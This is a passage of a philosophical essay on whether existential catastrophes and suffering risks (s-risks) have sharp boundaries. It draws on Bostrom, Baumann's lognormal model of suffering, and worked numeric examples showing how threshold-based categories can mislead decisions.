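The same approach works for Parfit's wars. Greaves's examples of existential catastrophes include a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. The chance of rebuilding presumably falls as the death toll rises. For example, it might be 90 per cent after a war that kills 99 per cent of people, 50 per cent after one that kills 99.9 per cent, and 10 per cent after one that kills 99.99 per cent. If a rebuilt civilisation would be worth 100 units and a ruined one nothing, the expected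 losses from these wars are 10, 50 and 90 units, compared with 100 for extinction. The expected loss then rises steeply with the death toll instead of arriving all at once at extinction.

This weakens the forum researcher's contrast but doesn't remove it. Between the first and last of these three wars, the death toll rises by 1 per cent and the expected loss becomes nine times as large, so counting deaths badly understates how much worse a disaster becomes near extinction. In a suffering catastrophe, adding 1 per cent more equally miserable victims adds about 1 per cent more suffering, however many victims there already are.

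### Two clusters or a continuum

A vague definition causes little trouble if few real cases are borderline. Suppose every likely future would lose either less than 5 per cent of its possible value or more than 95 per cent. Cut-offs at 50 and 90 per cent would then classify every future the same way. But if losses are spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent, 40 per cent of futures count as existential catastrophes under the 50 per cent cut-off but not under the 90 per cent one.

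Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this passage and calls a strong version of the idea "Dichotomy". Under Dichotomy, nearly all possible futures have either close to no value or some high positive value, and nothing people do can produce a future outside those two clusters.

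One argument for Dichotomy compares civilisation to an object passing a planet, where the planet's gravity either captures the object or doesn't. Perhaps any society good enough to reach 1 per cent of the best possible value will go on improving until it reaches 90 per cent. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator who learns what is good and doesn't care, or who avoids moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. Such a ruler could keep society at almost any level of value.

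Another argument is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses, which would make every future without it almost worthless by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise much more slowly than their physical causes, and pleasure may do the same. *Beyond Existential Risk* neither endorses nor rejects this argument.

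It gives more weight to two other considerations. First, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space, and the future's value would then depend on the share controlled by the better groups, which could be any fraction. Second, people should be unsure whether Dichotomy is true, and averaging a forecast that has two clusters with one that is spread out usually gives a spread-out forecast.

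The argument from divided resources is weaker if there are very many groups. A reader of *Against Maxipok* observed that good and bad territories would then average out, so most futures that reached this stage would have similar totals. Another reader defended a milder form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that prevent the best outcomes leave less than 10 per cent of the value otherwise possible. Some futures would still fall between the extremes, but perhaps few enough for the concept of existential risk to guide many decisions.

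Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025) is more pessimistic about the futures that humanity survives to see. It puts the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century above 80 per cent, but puts the expected value of the resulting future below 10 per cent of the best feasible one. This estimate counts against the idea that surviving civilisations usually end up near the best, but it doesn't show that futures are spread evenly, because an average of 10 per cent could also come from one near-best future for every nine worthless ones.

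Even if Dichotomy were true, it would not give s-risks a border. Its two clusters are worthless futures and excellent ones, and neither includes futures far worse than nothing. S-risks would have a natural border only if terrible futures formed their own cluster, separated by a gap from futures that are merely bad.

There is some reason to expect a small cluster of outcomes at the very bottom of the scale. *Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that a few future actors may try to create as much badness as possible, though far more will try to do good, and the efforts of those few would push outcomes to an extreme. But most of the suffering that writers on s-risks describe has other causes, such as the number of planets with wild animals, the number of digital minds doing forced work and the share of space that callous groups control. Each of these could take almost any value, so it would be surprising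 to find a natural gap in severity where the definitions require one.

### The case for working on the worst outcomes

The worst outcomes can matter most even if no sharp line separates them from lesser ones. DiGiovanni argues that people who want to reduce suffering should focus on the worst plausible outcomes, because turning one of those into a typical future would prevent many times more suffering than removing all suffering from a typical future.

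Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance of a typical future with 100 units of suffering and a 1 per cent chance of a terrible one with a million. Eliminating the suffering in the typical future would prevent 99 expected units. Lowering the chance of the terrible future to 0.9 per cent, and so raising the chance of the typical one to 99.1 per cent, would prevent about 1,000.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to think the real future resembles this example. First, people may abolish familiar kinds of suffering anyway, as they have already reduced disease and extended moral concern to more beings. Cultivated meat could end the demand for farmed animals, and digital minds may be easier to design for happiness than biological ones. Second, the universe seems to contain very little suffering compared with what it could hold, since there is no sign of any civilisation filling space with sentient minds.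 Suffering could therefore increase from today's level by much more than it could decrease.

The first reason is weaker. DiGiovanni acknowledges that future people may leave wild animals to suffer, either because they don't care or because they prefer nature undisturbed. The second reason shows only that terrible futures are possible. If a future with a million units of suffering had a one in 100 million chance of happening, its expected suffering would be 0.01 units, and the typical future would deserve nearly all the attention. DiGiovanni notes that there is no direct evidence of s-risks, and that most intelligent beings have goals other than causing suffering.

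One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who preferred to die could end their lives. The reader excepted suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists. The argument works best for free adults. An animal cannot choose to end its life, and neither can an uploaded mind like Greta in *Black Mirror*, whose owner controls the program she runs on.

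In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Baumann asks how concentrated future suffering is likely to be. He suggests several tests, such as whether the worst 1 per cent of outcomes account for more than half of all expected suffering, or the worst 5 per cent for more than 80 per cent. He calls these thresholds arbitrary. He also suggests modelling the amount of suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. Multiplying many such factors gives a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very high values. The length of the tail depends on a number called sigma.

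| Sigma | Suffering at the edge of the worst 1%, compared with the median | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% | Share in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 105 times | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | about 1,070 times | 75% | 96% |

Spending most of one's effort on the worst 1 per cent of outcomes is reasonable if sigma is 3, but if sigma is 1, it would mean ignoring more than nine-tenths of the expected suffering. But the curve is smooth in every row, so an outcome just inside the worst 1 per cent is almost identical to one just outside it, and it would not be a mistake to choose the worst 2 per cent instead.

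Nobody knows what sigma is. Baumann looks for guidance in other kinds of harm. The death tolls of wars have a very long tail, so it is at least plausible to concentrate on preventing the worst wars. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their money on the worst crimes. People don't usually organise their lives around extremely unlikely disasters. Baumann concludes that a significant share of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He adds that the worst outcomes may be terrible because suffering in them is hard to prevent, in which case effort might do more good elsewhere.

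Even an extremely long tail does not reduce the problem to a few scenarios. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* gives the example of a large collection of American English in which 135 words, or 0.27 per cent of the vocabulary, make up half the text. A list of 135 separate causes of suffering would still be long. Wealth in the United States in 2007 was less concentrated, with the richest 1 per cent owning 35 per cent of it and the poorest 60 per cent owning less than 5 per cent.

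The article concludes from such figures only that the low end deserves less attention. A tax collector with little time could ignore the poorest 60 per cent without losing much revenue, but would be foolish to visit only the richest household. Similarly, people who want to prevent suffering can set aside the mildest futures without knowing exactly where the worst ones begin. They may also do better with measures that help a little against many causes, especially since the worst cause could be one nobody has thought of yet.

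### What a vague category is good for

A category can be useful without a precise boundary. Vinding uses the term "continuum fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that two things are not clearly distinct because there is a continuum of cases between them. Perfectly bearable suffering differs from completely unbearable suffering, however people classify the cases in between. Similarly, if the threshold for an s-risk could lie anywhere from 10^29 to 10^31 victims, a disaster with 10^34 victims is still clearly above it and one with 10^11 is clearly below it.

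A category can also help people cooperate. In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future. The category of s-risks could similarly help the groups that Sotala and Gloor want to see cooperate, since they don't need a precise threshold to recognise a galaxy of tormented minds as a disaster.

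A sharp line becomes a problem when people consider only which side of it a risk falls on, and not how much suffering the risk involves. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes this complaint about Bostrom's work on existential risk. It criticises him for describing the worst disasters in history as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, and argues that his strict threshold is callous and too high to be useful. The charge of callousness is a little unfair, because Bostrom acknowledges in the same sentence that these events are tragic for the people affected. But a threshold does make it easy to forget the harms that fall below it.

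*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which considering only existential risk leads to a worse decision. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and governments can remove the danger by forming a strong world government. This would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make all of future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone who considered only existential risk would still choose the world government.

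The same mistake is possible with s-risks. Suppose the threshold for an s-risk is 100 units of suffering, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cause 101. A policy would prevent the disaster but would certainly cause five units of suffering in other ways. It would eliminate the only s-risk but raise expected suffering from about one unit to five.

Counting s-risks can also distort how people measure success. Suppose a disaster counts as an s-risk if it would cause at least 100 units of suffering. A charity that reduces a possible disaster from 101 units to 99 eliminates one s-risk. Another charity that reduces an equally likely disaster from 1,000 units to 200 eliminates none, although it prevents 400 times as much expected suffering.
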